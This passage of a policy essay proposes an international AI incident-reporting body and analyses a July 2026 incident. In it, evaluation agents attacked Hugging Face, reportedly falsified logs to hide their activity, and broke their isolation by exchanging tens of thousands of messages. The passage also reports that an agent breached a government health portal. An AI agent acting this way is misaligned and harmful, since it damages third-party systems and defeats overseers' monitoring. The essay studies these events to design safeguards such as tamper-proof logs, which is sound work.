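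The working party would publish every draft with its author's name, as WP.29 does. It would also publish every comment, which the drafters of the EU's code of practice did not do. Incident reports would stay confidential at first, with a public summary later.

Developers could submit papers and data and answer questions in open sessions, but they could not chair a group, write its minutes or supply its secretaries. The institutes would have to pay for staff that industry provides to WP.29 for free. The working party could also lend some travel money to small organisations, which often can't follow a text for two years in Geneva.

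The last element, inspection, comes from ICAO. Every two years, officials from two other parties would visit each country's reporting office, read a sample of its files and publish a short assessment. They would look for late reports and for incidents that the press had covered but no one had reported to the office.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation, lasted from 11 to 13 July. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press reports of its publication.

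| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the design would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | A notice from Hugging Face with the technical traces |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's 72 hours begin |
| 23 July | | OpenAI's notice is due |
| 19 August | | OpenAI's full report is due |
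| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | |

The design would not have stopped the attack, which ended before any notice was due. It would have brought an official notice by 23 July, twelve days before the 15-day limit in California's law would have run out. The notice from Hugging Face could have helped more, because an authority that received it on 16 July could have asked every developer running cyber evaluations that week to search its records, and might have found the source before OpenAI did.

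That search could also have failed if the developer had looked only at records its agents could edit. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A later annex on evaluation methods could require protection against tampering, as the driverless rules do, by having developers keep logs on a machine that the agents can't reach.

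Such an annex might also have prevented the attack. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A rule could require testers to confirm the isolation from outside before each run and to stop the run if agents start communicating. The rule would work only if somebody checked compliance, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, would probably choose the voluntary version. The binding version could still reach OpenAI if governments in Europe, Japan and Britain made reporting a condition of offering a service there.

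The planned US–China channel might not have been used for this incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country. The attack could fit that description because Hugging Face is American, but the agents were American too, so Washington would have had little reason to tell Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The incident probably would not have met that standard.

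Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing has no obvious place for that incident, but under a common rule Australia would have reported it on the same form.

A full report on how the agents broke in would also help attackers, so the short notice could go to every party and the technical details only to those whose systems were at risk. Triolo similarly thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Governments would also have to decide in advance whether they could suspend a party, as FATF can, since many would refuse to send even a short notice to Moscow.

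### Would it duplicate ISO?

SC 42 already writes AI standards, and both the United States and China vote on them. A new working party could waste the time of the same few experts, and companies might end up with two sets of definitions.

ISO standards and government rules overlap less than they appear to. Wasi and colleagues argue that laws should define acceptable behaviour, while technical standards specify how a company demonstrates it. ISO can describe a good procedure for investigating an incident, but it can't oblige one government to warn another or decide which authority receives a report. Vehicle regulators already divide the work this way for cybersecurity, between Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The working party could cite ISO's definitions wherever they exist and write only the rules that need governments' commitment.

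### Who would host it?

Finding a host is harder. WP.29 has a secretariat in Geneva and seven decades of practice. Its sister body WP.6 has principles for products with AI but no treaty to put them in. China is not a member of the OECD. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership, while China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference.

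The vehicle forum worked for six years before it had a treaty. An AI working party could also start without one, with the safety institutes sharing the secretarial work. China could be a full member of the working party without joining the institutes' network. UNECE is a plausible permanent home, because Washington and Beijing both voted for a text there in June. But its staff know vehicles and trade, so it would have to hire people who understand AI.

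Smaller countries have their own reason to distrust a club of institutes. Guterres said at the Barbados summit that a few powerful actors must not monopolise AI governance and that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Reporting is easier for them than testing, since an office with a few trained people can record what happened to a hospital's computers. The UN supports 27 centres for AI training and research in five regions, according to WAM, and some could help with reporting.

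### No American law

The binding version would leave out the United States, where most frontier developers work, at least until Congress acts. The voluntary version needs no new law, and American officials could give it some force without one. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could check whether the companies had filed their reports, and federal agencies could buy only from those that had. California could also accept the common form under its existing reporting law.

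These are fragile substitutes. Faveri and colleagues describe how President Biden ordered the government's standards agency to write guidelines for safe AI and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could drop the accord as quickly, and companies can leave it at any time.

The new Congress might pass something firmer. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises to China since the November elections. The elections could have the opposite effect on AI, because some Democrats want much stricter rules than Trump does. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (VOA). A law requiring incident reports would be more modest, and would let the United States join the binding version without accepting anyone else's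 judgement of whether a model is safe.
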